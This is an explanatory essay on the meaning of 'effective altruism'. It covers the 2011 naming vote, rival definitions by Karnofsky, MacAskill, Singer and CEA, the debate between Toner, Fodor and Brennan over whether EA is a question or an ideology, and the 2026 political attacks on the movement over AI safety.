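# Defining effective altruism: question, project or ideology

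## What does "effective altruism" name, and where did the term come from?

Effective altruism, often shortened to EA, is the attempt to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and then to act on the answer. The term also names the social movement that formed around this attempt in Oxford about fifteen years ago. Tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries now apply the idea, according to *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the movement's main website. They compare charities before choosing where to give, or choose a career for the good they can do in it.

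Most of their effort goes to a few problem areas, which they call causes: global health and poverty, the welfare of farmed animals, the prevention of pandemics, and AI safety, which is work to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, though global health has for years received much more money, Zachary Robinson says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Robinson heads the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement without directing it. In surveys of the community, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose priority has risen steadily since the surveys first included them, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

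The movement's work on AI has made it political enemies. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September 2026, and that a Pentagon under secretary called the ideology "dangerous". Robinson replied to attacks like these that it is false to equate EA with AI safety, and pointed to where the movement's money goes. The under secretary used the term for a set of beliefs, while Robinson used it for a group of people and their spending. People inside the movement have also disagreed about what the term covers for most of its history.

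### The vote of December 2011

The term "effective altruism" arose from the need to name an organisation. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. A sister organisation, 80,000 Hours, opened informally in February 2011 to advise people on careers. By about August the two organisations planned to register as one charity so that they could employ staff, but the umbrella body had only a working title, "High Impact Alliance". In *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, MacAskill (2014) used old emails to reconstruct what happened next.

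The organisers also lacked a word for the people they hoped to attract. They usually used the joke term "super-hardcore do-gooder", and in October 2011 MacAskill complained to colleagues that not having a better one had been a real obstacle. The directors of the two organisations decided to settle both matters with a single vote. One organiser sorted everyone's suggestions into three lists: words for an ethical outlook ("altruist", "humanist", "utilitarian", the invented "benetarian"), words for pursuing it to the full ("effective", "rational", "optimal", "hardcore"), and words for a group. Fifteen combinations reached the shortlist, including Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community, Alliance for Rational Compassion and Big Visions Network.

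Seventeen people voted, and "Centre for Effective Altruism", which MacAskill had argued for, won by a clear margin. Michelle Hutchinson, soon to be one of the first paid staff, preferred "rational altruism", and another faction wanted "strategic altruism", but nobody minded very much.

The date of the vote is slightly uncertain. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, gives 3 December 2011, while the earlier history gives 5 December. The emails fit 5 December a little better, since the organiser asked for ideas by nine on a Sunday evening, before the final ballot, and 5 December was a Monday. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* says the term was coined in 2012, which looks like a mistake.

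The voters chose a name for a legal entity and for a type of person, but they did not define it. CEA first published a definition in 2017. Nobody minded the lack of one at the time, because nobody expected the phrase to spread. CEA was meant to have no public presence, and MacAskill thought the idea was too abstract to catch on.

The term caught on within about eighteen months. In March 2012, Jeff Kaufman (2012) listed eight names still in use in *A Name for a Movement?*, including "smart giving" and "efficient charity", and was leaning towards "smart giving" or "effective giving". By February 2013, Kaufman had added a note that the community seemed to have standardized on "effective altruism". GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, used "rational altruism" for a while before switching. MacAskill gives most of the credit for establishing the term to a TED talk that the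 philosopher Peter Singer recorded in March 2013.

Others had put the two words together before the Oxford group did. Readers of MacAskill's history found a 2003 wiki page titled "EffectiveAltruism", whose author argued that $1,000 would do more lasting good if it went to work on the "Singularity", the hoped-for arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, than to an AIDS foundation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, used "effective altruist" in 2007 but declined credit for coining the term, reasoning that the idea has only so many possible names. The present use of the term comes from the vote, but the practice of ranking causes under this name is at least eight years older.

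### Four things under one name

With no agreed definition, people put the phrase to whatever use they needed. Giving What We Can explains effective altruism under three headings, as a question, a research field and a social movement. The movement's home page, *Find the best ways to help others*, has two: a philosophy and a movement. MacAskill (2017), in *Effective Altruism*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, calls it "an idea with a community built around it". Research and action belong together as one project, and room has to be found for the moral claims that many supporters and most critics have in mind. That makes four senses, which are easiest to tell apart in use:

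- A question: "Effective altruism begins with asking how this money could help people most."
- A project of research and action: "She does effective altruism at weekends, comparing charities and giving to the one that comes out best."
- A set of moral claims: "Effective altruism is right that a stranger's child matters as much as a neighbour's."
- A community: "Effective altruism held a conference in New York in October."

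A person can accept one of these without being involved in the rest. Pummer and MacAskill (2019), in their encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism*, argue that many people pursue the project without having heard of the community, and that some, such as the Chinese philosopher Mozi, did so millennia ago. They add that most effective altruists would leave the movement if they came to think that membership kept them from doing the most good.

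Objections to effective altruism in one sense do not apply to it in another either. A moral claim can be false, but a question cannot, though it may be idle or badly put. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder Sam Bankman-Fried, until then the public face of EA, turned out to be a fraudster. This was evidence about the community and arguably about what its moral claims encourage, but not about whether bednets save more lives per dollar than school meals.

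Writers still switch between the senses, often within a line or two. Olvera (2026) defends the movement against the Trump administration's attacks. The title begins *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* but ends with the complaint that it is "being judged by its loudest minority", which describes a community rather than a question.

### The moral vocabulary

The arguments over the term rely on a few words from moral philosophy. Suppose a donor has $5,500 to give away, which GiveWell estimates is roughly the average cost of saving a child's life in a poor country with insecticide-treated bednets. She could instead give it to her town's hospital or to a trust that protects a wetland.

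A normative claim is a claim about what someone ought to do, such as "She ought to buy the nets." The claim "She is trying to find out where the money would do the most good" is descriptive, and someone can agree with it while thinking she has no duty to give anything.

She is maximizing if she looks for the best use of the $5,500, not just a good one. She is cause-neutral if she starts out open to health, animals, wetlands or any other cause, and chooses among them by how much good the money would do.

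Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal benefits, whoever receives them. An impartial donor values a year of healthy life equally for a neighbour and for a stranger in Malawi. Pummer and MacAskill point out that she may still put the poorer of two strangers first, so long as she does so because that person is worse off and not because of who they are.

Welfarism is the view that how good a situation is depends only on the wellbeing of those in it. To a welfarist, a wetland is worth saving for the sake of the people and animals whose lives go better because of it. A donor who thinks the wetland is valuable in itself, even if no creature ever gained from it, is not a welfarist.

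Consequentialist theories hold that whether an act is right depends only on its outcomes. Suppose the donor promised the $5,500 to the hospital last year. Most people would say that the promise itself gives her a reason to keep it. For a consequentialist, the promise matters only because of the effects of breaking it, such as disappointing the hospital's staff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses a broken promise to illustrate this.

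Utilitarianism is the consequentialist theory that we ought always to bring about the greatest total wellbeing. On this theory, the donor ought to send the $5,500 wherever it would add the most wellbeing. She also ought to give another $5,500 from her savings if that would benefit others more than losing it would harm her.

A side constraint is a moral limit that one may not break even to do more good. If the donor could save a second child by stealing from her employer, a side constraint against theft would forbid it, however much good it would do. Consequentialists usually condemn the theft too, but because of its effects. Cummiskey (2020) explains in *Consequentialism* that consequentialist theories rule out no action on principle alone, while deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong in themselves.

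### Five early definitions

The voters had not defined the term, and in the years after the vote people defined it in different ways. MacAskill collects five definitions. The earliest is by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, in GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013). MacAskill's own comes from his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*, and Singer's from an essay in the Boston Review, Singer (2015). The last two come from a 2016 introduction on the movement's website and the opening of the Wikipedia article as it stood in 2018.

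| Definition | What kind of thing EA is | Maximizing? | An obligation? | Evidence? | "Good" or "others"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky for GiveWell | an attempt | yes | no | no | doing good |
| MacAskill's book | a question and the search for an answer | yes | no | yes | neither: making a "difference" |
| Singer | an idea about what we should do | yes | yes | no | doing good |
| 2016 introduction | a research field and a community | yes | no | yes | helping others |
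| Wikipedia | a philosophy and a social movement | yes | no | yes | benefiting others |

All four senses of the term appear in the second column, two of them in a single definition. Maximization is the only element common to all five definitions, and even that is ambiguous. The donor can maximize by getting the most out of the $5,500, or by giving more than $5,500. Karnofsky's wording, about each dollar and hour "that we have", could mean either. MacAskill concedes that earlier definitions left this unclear.

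Whether a definition refers to "good" or "others" determines whether it covers protecting the wetland. A donor who values the wetland for its own sake can call protecting it doing good, but would struggle to say whom the gift benefits. MacAskill groups the 2015 definition with those that refer to doing good, although the quoted sentence has "the biggest difference I can" instead of the word "good".

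Only Singer's definition contains an obligation. The version in MacAskill's chapter leaves out a sentence that affects how demanding that obligation is. In the full passage, Singer writes that obeying the usual rules against stealing, cheating, hurting and killing is not enough, "or at least not enough" for people who live in material comfort and have money or time to spare. The obligation therefore falls on the well-off, and Singer adds it to the ordinary rules without proposing to replace them. A minimally acceptable ethical life requires a substantial part of one's spare resources, and a fully ethical one requires doing the most good one can. This is clearly a normative claim, but it is less clear whether it amounts to utilitarianism, since the passage does not settle whether one should break an ordinary rule to do more good.

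Singer's definition is the only exception in the table, but Karnofsky's is partly one too. His sentence looks like a description of an activity, and MacAskill counts it as one. But the next sentence in GiveWell's post describes effective altruism as "a way of thinking about morality that insists on maximization", which is much closer to a moral outlook than to an activity. If MacAskill had quoted that sentence too, the count of four descriptions to one obligation would have been harder to defend.

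These phrases were written for a general audience, so their exact wording shouldn't be read too closely. MacAskill puts little weight on wording such as "is about" or "is based on", and notes that only the 2016 introduction has the grammatical form of a definition. But Singer's "should" is deliberate, and it changes how the donor is judged. If she gives her $5,500 to the local hospital because she was born there, then by Wikipedia's definition she has done nothing wrong and is simply not doing effective altruism, while by Singer's she has fallen short of a fully ethical life.

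## Is effective altruism a question or an ideology?

In 2014 Helen Toner, who was then organising an EA group in Melbourne and later sat on the board of OpenAI, argued that effective altruism should be understood as a question first, ahead of the term's other senses. Her essay, *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*, begins with three questions newcomers ask, none of which she thinks makes sense: how to define effective altruism, what it claims, and what one has to believe or do to be an effective altruist.

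### Toner's argument

Toner finds only a question at the core of effective altruism: "How can I do the most good, with the resources available to me?" Feminism and secularism, in Toner's view, each answer a question. Feminism's answer is that men and women should be equal, and secularism's is that the church should have no role in government. Someone who asks several feminists what feminism claims will hear slightly different things, but can put together a good idea of its core.

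If Toner is right that effective altruism is a question, the movement's causes are best guesses, and members who give to bednets should stop as soon as they find something better. Newcomers who care about a different cause may have a better answer, so members can honestly tell them that they hope to have their minds changed. Asking who counts as an effective altruist also becomes pointless, because anyone sincerely trying to find out how to do the most good is already taking part. Toner even advised people not to call themselves effective altruists.

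Much of the later dispute already appears in the comments under the essay. Robert Wiblin, later the host of 80,000 Hours' podcast, agreed that no particular conclusion should define EA, but thought the question came with a method. His method includes treating everyone as roughly equally important, giving some weight to animals, comparing all the options with an open mind, and acting on the result. Toner replied that she would include this if she rewrote the essay, and that she had not been trying to give a formal definition, "just trying to change the feeling or connotations around it". These are large concessions, because Wiblin's additions make effective altruism a question plus several commitments, and many people reject the commitment to treating everyone as roughly equally important.

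Other commenters attacked the contrast with feminism. They argued that feminists can take equality as their premise and ask how society falls short of it, and that effective altruists also have a premise, which is that people should devote their lives to doing all the good they can, or at least go some way towards that. Toner accepted that her whole post would be wrong if this were the core idea of EA, but she doubted that it was, because she found no "should" in the introductions she had linked to. One critic suspected that it had been left out for the sake of public relations. A year later, Singer included it in his definition, the only early one that contains an obligation.

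Feminism and effective altruism each have a commitment that members cannot abandon, but effective altruism's is more abstract. A feminist must remain committed to equality, whereas an effective altruist can give up any cause as long as she still aims to do more good rather than less.

### Fodor's reply

James Fodor published the fullest reply in June 2019. He uses "ideology" neutrally, to mean a set of beliefs and perspectives that shapes how people see the world, and thinks nobody can investigate anything without one. People who share an ideology favour certain questions and certain ways of answering them, so they take some answers seriously and hardly notice others. Libertarians, for example, look at how any event affects individual freedom, and are suspicious of arguments that state intervention makes the economy more efficient.

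Fodor agrees that effective altruists ask Toner's question, but points out that they could have asked a different one. A virtue ethicist would ask what a good person would do about extreme poverty, and a Marxist would ask which social systems cause the most suffering and how to dismantle them. Asking how to do the most good assumes that one can compare the value of different causes, that the consequences matter most, and that past ties to the people one might help matter little. Suppose the donor with $5,500 is choosing between bednets and her town's hospital, which once treated her mother for free. She may feel that she owes the hospital something. If she asks only where the money would do the most good, she has excluded that debt as a reason before comparing the two.

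Fodor's complaint about methods is weaker. He argues that effective altruists rely on experiments, mathematical models and abstract philosophy, and neglect sociology, ethnography, historical case studies and regression analysis, a statistical technique for estimating how one quantity varies with others. Commenters replied that development economists use regressions constantly, and that GiveWell's recommendation of deworming charities depends largely on a couple of them. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, had commissioned more than ten historical case studies. However, one of these commenters agreed with Fodor that effective altruists had almost completely ignored sociology.

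Fodor's best argument is a comparison with AI safety. He reduces the usual case for this cause to three premises: experts think that superhuman AI may arrive within decades, it could go catastrophically wrong, and few people are working to prevent that. He then constructs similar arguments for three other causes:

- **Replacing global capitalism.** Many experts on politics and sociology think it causes enormous suffering, and few people work on practical alternatives.
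- **Philosophy of religion.** Many religions teach that people with the wrong beliefs face endless suffering, and few people systematically compare the evidence for each religion.
- **Resource depletion.** Many scientists expect disastrous effects, and few people study how to respond over the very long term.

Fodor argues that effective altruists had not seriously compared these causes with AI safety, but he does not claim that the causes are better. When he searched the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, he found nothing on resource depletion and only one explicit plan for socialism, which had three upvotes and no comments.

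Several people tried to make the comparison in reply. One estimated that each of Fodor's alternatives had received more than $10 billion a year, against tens of millions for AI safety. Fodor had already partly answered this by noting that a crowded field can contain a neglected problem, as AI research did. Another commenter argued that AI safety is different because a safe superintelligence could solve all the other problems, and added that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had studied risks unrelated to new technology years earlier. So the choice of AI had received some scrutiny. But the $10 billion figures were guesses made for the reply, which supports Fodor's suspicion that nobody had worked out the comparison before.

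The most damaging objection was to Fodor's definition of ideology. One commenter pointed out that climate scientists also favour certain questions and methods and dismiss some answers, and that this does not make climate science an ideology. The commenter proposed a narrower test, under which a movement is ideological if its members mix their values with factual claims that they take for granted. This test is better, and it makes much of Fodor's essay irrelevant, since favouring a question or a method is no longer enough to make a movement ideological. His AI comparison is still relevant, because it concerns factual claims about which problems are most promising.

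### Shared beliefs and "EA judo"

Ozy Brennan, a writer within the movement, has a different complaint about Toner's question: nearly everyone who tries to be good would endorse it. Nobody wants to do less good than they could for no reason. The question therefore cannot explain why this particular group worries about insects and rogue AI. Brennan's explanation is that effective altruists do unusual things because they believe unusual things, and that most of them share nine beliefs:

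- One should act so as to make people as well-off as possible.
- The wellbeing of every creature that can have it matters about equally, whatever one's personal ties.
- Numbers help with many problems.
- One should act on a well-supported conclusion even if it seems absurd.
- People reason best by updating on evidence, watching for their own biases and debating openly.
- One should aim to have a large effect on the world.
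- The way to choose a cause is by its importance, its tractability (how easy it is to make progress) and how neglected it is.
- The past was terrible and the future will be strange.
- Politics should be liberal, economically informed and incremental.

Brennan adds that no effective altruist believes everything in the series of posts that sets these out. Fodor's own list also includes a focus on maximizing good outcomes and a taste for formal reasoning. Unlike Brennan's nine, it includes the rejection of religion and the belief that technology changes the world more than political reform does. Neither list is based on a survey of the community, so they are the impressions of two well-informed people. Still, they overlap enough that it is hard to believe effective altruists share only a question.

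Defenders of effective altruism can turn many criticisms to their advantage. Michael Nielsen (2022), a physicist and writer who is not an effective altruist, calls this "EA judo". When a critic objects that bednets are the wrong thing to fund, or that effective altruists undervalue science because its benefits are hard to measure, the effective altruist replies that this is a claim about how to do the most good and asks for evidence. The critic is then taking part in the project without meaning to. Nielsen estimates that at least half of the outside criticism he has heard can be answered this way. His example is an interview in which Wiblin did this repeatedly to Russ Roberts, who had presented himself as disagreeing with EA.

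Nielsen admires the way effective altruism (EA) treats criticism of its methods as help in doing more good, a move he calls "EA judo". He compares EA to science, because its community tries to keep improving an answer, and contrasts it with most ideologies, which he finds rather static. But he thinks that too much judo is a sign of trouble. Defenders of communism can always reply that a failed state was not truly communist, but if the failures continue, something is wrong with the principles. In his view, many people who dislike EA don't object to doing good better but doubt that EA's institutions can live up to that aim.

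Judo also fails against anyone who rejects the question. A critic who tells the donor that the hospital would save more lives than the nets is offering a rival answer, which fits Toner's framing. But the framing doesn't cover a critic who tells her that she owes the hospital a debt even if the nets would save more lives, because that critic isn't answering the question.

The usual defence of Toner is that she was describing an aspiration. One commenter on Fodor's essay read her this way and thought that calling EA an ideology felt like giving up. Another accepted that there was an ideology but wanted to put the question first, so that members would keep revising their beliefs. Even a reader who credits Toner's essay with shaping their idea of effective altruism thinks it blurs the line between how the world is and how she would like it to be. Read as advice, the essay is compatible with nearly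 everything in Fodor's reply, since one can advise people to hold their beliefs loosely while admitting that they have them.

### Do effective altruists change their minds?

If Toner's question guides the movement, its members should sometimes change causes. In the 2019 survey of the community, 42 per cent of respondents had changed the cause they prioritized since joining. Zachary Robinson cited this figure in 2024, soon after he became head of CEA, and inferred that thousands of people had switched. He had switched too. He had dismissed AI safety as a delusion of privileged technologists, and changed his mind after many hours of talking with people who shared his values but not his priorities.

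The 42 per cent figure is good evidence that joining does not commit people to one cause, but weaker evidence that they switched because of arguments. It would also include people who adopted the causes their friends or employers favour, and would mostly miss people who changed their minds and left. It would help to know how many moved towards the causes that insiders prefer and how many moved away from them. There is also no comparison with environmentalists or party members, who may change priorities just as often. Someone who moves from bednets to AI safety may still hold all nine of Brennan's beliefs and never have considered the causes Fodor complained about.

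The programme of CEA's conferences shows what the organisers thought worth presenting to members. In 2023, 33 per cent of main-stage content at its EA Global conferences covered questions common to several causes, such as how to choose between them. Of the rest, 64 per cent was about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), 21 per cent about global health and development, and 15 per cent about animal welfare. As shares of all main-stage content, these are roughly 43, 14 and 10 per cent.

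A third of the programme is a lot of space for the general question and the skills it needs, and Robinson points out that the share would be higher if meetups and workshops were included. The tilt towards existential risk proves little by itself, because people who honestly compared causes would probably not rate them all equally. An even split might only mean that the organisers wanted to keep everyone happy. The figures also don't describe the movement as a whole, since much more of its money goes to global health.

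The way CEA sets its priorities is more telling. Robinson explains that CEA lacks deep expertise in comparing causes, so it has deferred to some extent to experts and people in key roles. He worries that this creates an echo chamber. CEA might survey people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leading figures in the movement, and use their answers to justify more emphasis on existential risk. It would then invite more people who work on existential risk to the next forum, and their answers would justify still more emphasis. Robinson calls this "a self-reinforcing cycle". He also notes that highly engaged members are already selected for agreeing with current EA ideas.

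Fodor had described much the same mechanism, in which a community keeps reaching the same answers because of who is doing the inquiry. Robinson does not show that this has distorted CEA's choices, and he also defends its emphasis on existential risk on other grounds. But if the head of CEA cannot rule it out, outsiders have little reason to assume that the movement's priorities result from open inquiry alone.

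### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 the question of whether EA is an ideology became a matter of national politics in the United States. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that EA and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology". The Department of War's post "Americanism, not effective altruism" appeared the same week. Nolan and Forlini report these remarks alongside Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's attack on the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, but Hegseth made that attack earlier in the year, during a dispute over military access to the AI company Anthropic's models. The EA Forum post *Department of War* has his longer statement.

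The most detailed attack was a memo that circulated in the White House later in September. It was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. Curi and Caputo (2026) do not name the adviser in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. eNCA calls it "a White House memo", which overstates its official standing. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living.

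This distorts a view that many effective altruists do hold. An impartial donor does not prefer foreigners to citizens, but she will send her $5,500 to Malawi if it would save a child there and do much less at home. Someone who thinks citizens should come first will object to that. The adviser was attacking the moral claims, particularly impartiality.

Singer answered in October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He describes effective altruism as a movement built around a "simple question" (Toner's) and denies that it puts shrimp over families. A few paragraphs later he suggests that people ask themselves a different question, "what is my responsibility to others?" Asking this presupposes that they have one, which is close to the obligation in his 2015 definition. He also points to donors who have given $1.4 billion through GiveWell to charities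 expected to save over 340,000 lives. This is a good defence of the community, but a reader can accept it without agreeing that EA is only a question.

Olvera lists the questions that effective altruists ask of a project, such as how many people it helps, whether anyone else is already working on it, and whether it works when tested. These useful questions also make up a method for choosing between causes, which Brennan counts among the movement's beliefs. Olvera also thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement in practice, since many people now join it because they care about AI. By Olvera's account, those who think AI will probably wipe out humanity are a loud minority even within AI safety.

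This supports Robinson's denial that EA is AI safety. He had made the same distinction in 2024, before the dispute. But the distinction has been hard to maintain in public. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, describes effective altruists as people who focus on reducing harm from AI. By that description, someone who gives a tenth of her income for bednets and never thinks about AI is not an effective altruist.

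### Can Toner's question settle who counts?

The dispute soon turned to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Curi and Caputo report that the memo's author named him among the people who built the EA network. Torres, a harsh critic of effective altruism, also calls him one of "the very first EAs" and Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member of the movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said "I don't identify with that terminology". She is married to Holden Karnofsky, who wrote GiveWell's early definition of effective altruism and now works at Anthropic.

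Under Toner's framing, Amodei counts as an effective altruist if he is honestly trying to work out how to do the most good. His refusal of the label makes no difference, since Toner herself advised against using it. But then Michael counts too, if he sincerely believes that American dominance in AI would do the most good. Few people on either side would accept that result, and outsiders have no reliable way to check anyone's sincerity. The test also makes it easy for defenders to disown people such as Bankman-Fried by saying that he was never honestly trying, which is the kind of excuse Nielsen warns about.

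Self-description is not much more reliable. Compact's *misanthropic altruism* reports that scandals led many effective altruists to renounce the name, while the ideas endured. Outsiders can also stretch the term. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, applies the label "EA formation" to the whole rationalist community, a neighbouring group that grew up around blogs on human reasoning. With Brennan's list, an investigator would at least know what to look for in someone's public statements. One commenter on the list wanted to add trust in the movement's institutions and leaders, because the list might otherwise fit Bill Gates.

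Toner wanted to stop people worrying about who counts as an effective altruist, and her advice is sensible for a newcomer at a local meetup. It is little help in judging whether a network of people shaped a company, which requires looking at who worked with whom and who paid. Scribner notes that *Time* magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. These ties are evidence about the company's origins whether or not Amodei accepts the label.

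## What do the official definitions say, and how have they changed?

Toner was giving advice, so she could leave the boundaries of effective altruism vague. MacAskill wanted clearer boundaries when he drafted CEA's definition. He thought social movements fail by default, and that this one had no good way to deal with people who represented it badly. Members could only act themselves, which was slow and unpleasant and risked being unfair to the accused. So he proposed guiding principles for the whole movement, and a panel of members who would make recommendations to the community when someone violated them.

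### The 2017 document

Other members worried that the plan might give one organisation or panel too much influence, that trying to agree on principles might end in squabbling, and that enforcing an official "EA view" would make the movement less flexible. In response, MacAskill scaled the plan back. In March 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published only its own understanding of effective altruism, and invited other organisations to adopt it if they agreed. There was still a panel, but its role was nearly the opposite of the one first proposed, as its four members would advise CEA on CEA's own controversial decisions.

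CEA defined effective altruism as using "evidence and reason" to work out how to "benefit others as much as possible", and acting on the answer. It defined the community separately, as people who do this and also make benefiting others "a significant part of their lives". Five guiding principles followed:

- Commitment to others: members are willing to take significant personal action to help, though each decides what that means.
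- Scientific mindset: they act on the best available evidence and reasoning, and look for informed criticism of their own views.
- Openness: they don't commit in advance to any cause or group of beneficiaries, and they change their plans when good arguments count against them.
- Integrity: they try to be honest and trustworthy, and follow the rules of conduct that allow communities to thrive.
- Collaborative spirit: they keep the community friendly and treat people with other worldviews and backgrounds respectfully.

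MacAskill hoped the document would protect the idea from dilution and corruption. His example of dilution was someone giving $5 a month to a charity with low overheads and calling it effective altruism. By corruption he meant people coming to think that EA consists only of earning money to give to charities backed by randomized trials.

The openness principle deals with corruption fairly well, but dilution is harder to prevent. CEA's definition of effective altruism excludes the $5 donor only because she chose her charity for its low overheads, which are a poor guide to how much good a charity does. If she reads GiveWell's research and sends her $5 to a bednet charity instead, she is doing effective altruism. Only the definition of the community would still exclude her, because $5 a month is not a significant part of most people's lives.

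The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) lists eleven organisations and five individuals as supporters of the principles. MacAskill describes them as the large majority of the community's leaders. He says that no definition is official, but that CEA's comes closest. The list shows slightly less independent support than its length suggests, because CEA was founded to house two of the eleven organisations, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. GiveWell is missing, although its co-founders Elie Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky signed as individuals. Singer also signed, although only two years earlier he had defined effective altruism more strongly, as the idea that we should do the most good we can.

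### MacAskill's two projects

CEA wrote its sentence for the general public. In 2019 MacAskill, who had led the drafting, gave philosophers a more precise version with two clauses. The first describes the intellectual project of using evidence and careful reasoning to find out how to "maximize the good with a given unit of resources", where the good is tentatively understood in "impartial welfarist terms". The second describes the practical project of using these findings to try to improve the world.

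MacAskill compares writing such a definition to engineering. Most moral philosophers try to discover what morality requires, much as scientists try to discover general truths. But a philosopher can also design a new moral concept because the world would be better if people used it, much as engineers use science to build things that benefit society. MacAskill sets two tests for the definition. It should fit what people described as effective altruists actually do and how the community's leaders understand the term. It should also have as much public value as possible, which means being acceptable to people with many different moral views but definite enough to change what they do.

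To challenge the definition, a critic therefore has to argue that it misdescribes the movement or that a different concept would be more useful, since showing that morality requires something else doesn't refute it.

Two of the definition's features are uncontroversial within the movement. It is maximizing, like the five earlier definitions, but the words "a given unit of resources" remove their ambiguity about how much to give. The donor is doing effective altruism if she gets the most good out of her $5,500, and the definition doesn't require her to give more. The definition is also "science-aligned", in a broad sense that covers surveys, theoretical models and careful argument as well as randomized trials, because nobody can run a trial to find the probability of human extinction in the next two centuries.

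MacAskill discusses at greater length his decision to leave out normative claims, such as a duty to make sacrifices like giving at least 10 per cent of one's income. In a 2015 survey of the community's leaders, 80 per cent opposed including a sacrifice component and 12.5 per cent supported it. MacAskill adds that a duty would put off people who don't believe in strong obligations to help others, and would draw attention away from the more neglected question of how to help most. Giving What We Can tried presenting its pledge both as an obligation and as an opportunity, and presenting it as an opportunity worked much better. He acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal, and it supports the definition's public value more than its accuracy.

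His evidence about ordinary members supports him less well. He writes that only some of them believe in an obligation to engage in effective altruism, and cites a 2017 survey of 1,843 members. But 56.5 per cent of them chose "moral duty" or "obligation" as the better description of effective altruism, against 37.7 per cent for "opportunity". The survey did not offer "both", which 42 per cent had chosen in 2015, when only 21 per cent chose "obligation" alone. Members can believe in a duty without wanting it in the definition. Still, obligation would have been harder to leave out if the definition had to fit the members' understanding as well as the leaders'.

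A definition could also include a conditional duty that if you are trying to do good with some of your money, you ought to do as much good with it as you can without breaking any side constraint. MacAskill leaves this out too, though he thinks the case for doing so is weaker. Of the leaders, 70 per cent wanted a non-normative definition and 20 per cent a normative one. MacAskill also doubts that anyone could state the duty in a form most people would accept. Suppose a donor has already given most of her savings to bednets and now wants to give $200 to the hospital that treated her mother. Reasonable people disagree about whether she ought to give that to bednets too. A vaguer claim, that she has some reason to do the most good, would be too weak to be interesting.

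### Whose good, and what counts as good?

The remaining feature, tentative impartial welfarism, had the least support. Among the leaders, 52.5 per cent wanted the definition to include welfarism and impartiality, and 25 per cent did not. MacAskill doesn't give the number of respondents, but all the percentages he reports from this survey are multiples of 2.5, which would fit a group of 40. In that case, 21 would have been in favour and 10 against.

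MacAskill needed to restrict what counts as good. Without a restriction, a white supremacist who carefully researched how to advance white people would be practising effective altruism. But a definition tied to one exact theory, such as the view that only the total of pleasure minus pain matters, would exclude many people already in the movement. He considered allowing any "reasonable" view, but then he would have had to explain what makes a view reasonable. That definition would also have misdescribed a community whose research organisations concentrate on wellbeing and count everyone's interests equally.

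He states his solution as a formal condition. Two worlds that contain the same finite group of people are equally good if we can pair each person in one world with a person in the other who has the same level of wellbeing, with nobody left over.

Impartiality requires that it make no difference which person has the better life. Suppose the only people are Ann and Ben. In world A, Ann's wellbeing is 10 and Ben's is 2. In world B, Ann's is 2 and Ben's is 10. Each person in A can be paired with a different person in B who is equally well off, so the worlds are equally good. Anyone who prefers world A because Ann is white, or because she is a compatriot, rejects this condition.

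World C is the same as world A except that a fire has destroyed a vault of paintings that nobody would ever have seen. Ann is still at 10 and Ben is still at 2, so we can pair each of them with themselves, and C is exactly as good as A. According to welfarism, the loss of the art makes the world worse only if it makes someone's life worse.

But suppose Ann would have enjoyed the paintings, and losing them brings her down to 8. Ann is worse off and Ben is no better off, so this world ought to be worse than A. The condition doesn't imply that, because it only identifies worlds that are equally good and never ranks one above another. A misanthrope who wanted as little wellbeing as possible could accept it, provided he didn't mind whose wellbeing was low. MacAskill does write, in ordinary language, that doing good is about promoting wellbeing, but the formal condition he then introduces with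 "more precisely" is weaker than that.

Some of this weakness is useful. Compare world A with a world in which Ann and Ben are both at 5. A utilitarian prefers A because its total is 12 rather than 10, while an egalitarian may prefer the equal world. MacAskill wants to include both, and the condition does. He also wants to include sufficientarians, who think what matters is that everyone has enough. Some of them would say that if 8 is enough for Ann, raising her to 10 makes the world no better. The condition would exclude them if it added that a world is better whenever someone is better off and nobody is worse off.

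The condition fits less well with another of MacAskill's aims, which is to allow different views about how to weight the wellbeing of different creatures. Someone might give a hen's wellbeing half the weight of a human's. If a hen takes Ben's place, with Ann at 10 and the hen at 2, the weighted total is 11. If they swap levels, it is 7. This person thinks the first world is better, but under the condition the two are equal. One can avoid the conflict by treating this as a disagreement about how to measure wellbeing. Perhaps a hen's life is never rich enough to reach 10, so the swap could not happen. But someone who accepts that the hen is at 10, and still discounts its wellbeing because it is a hen, violates the condition, even though MacAskill seems to want to include such people.

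### What "tentatively" leaves open

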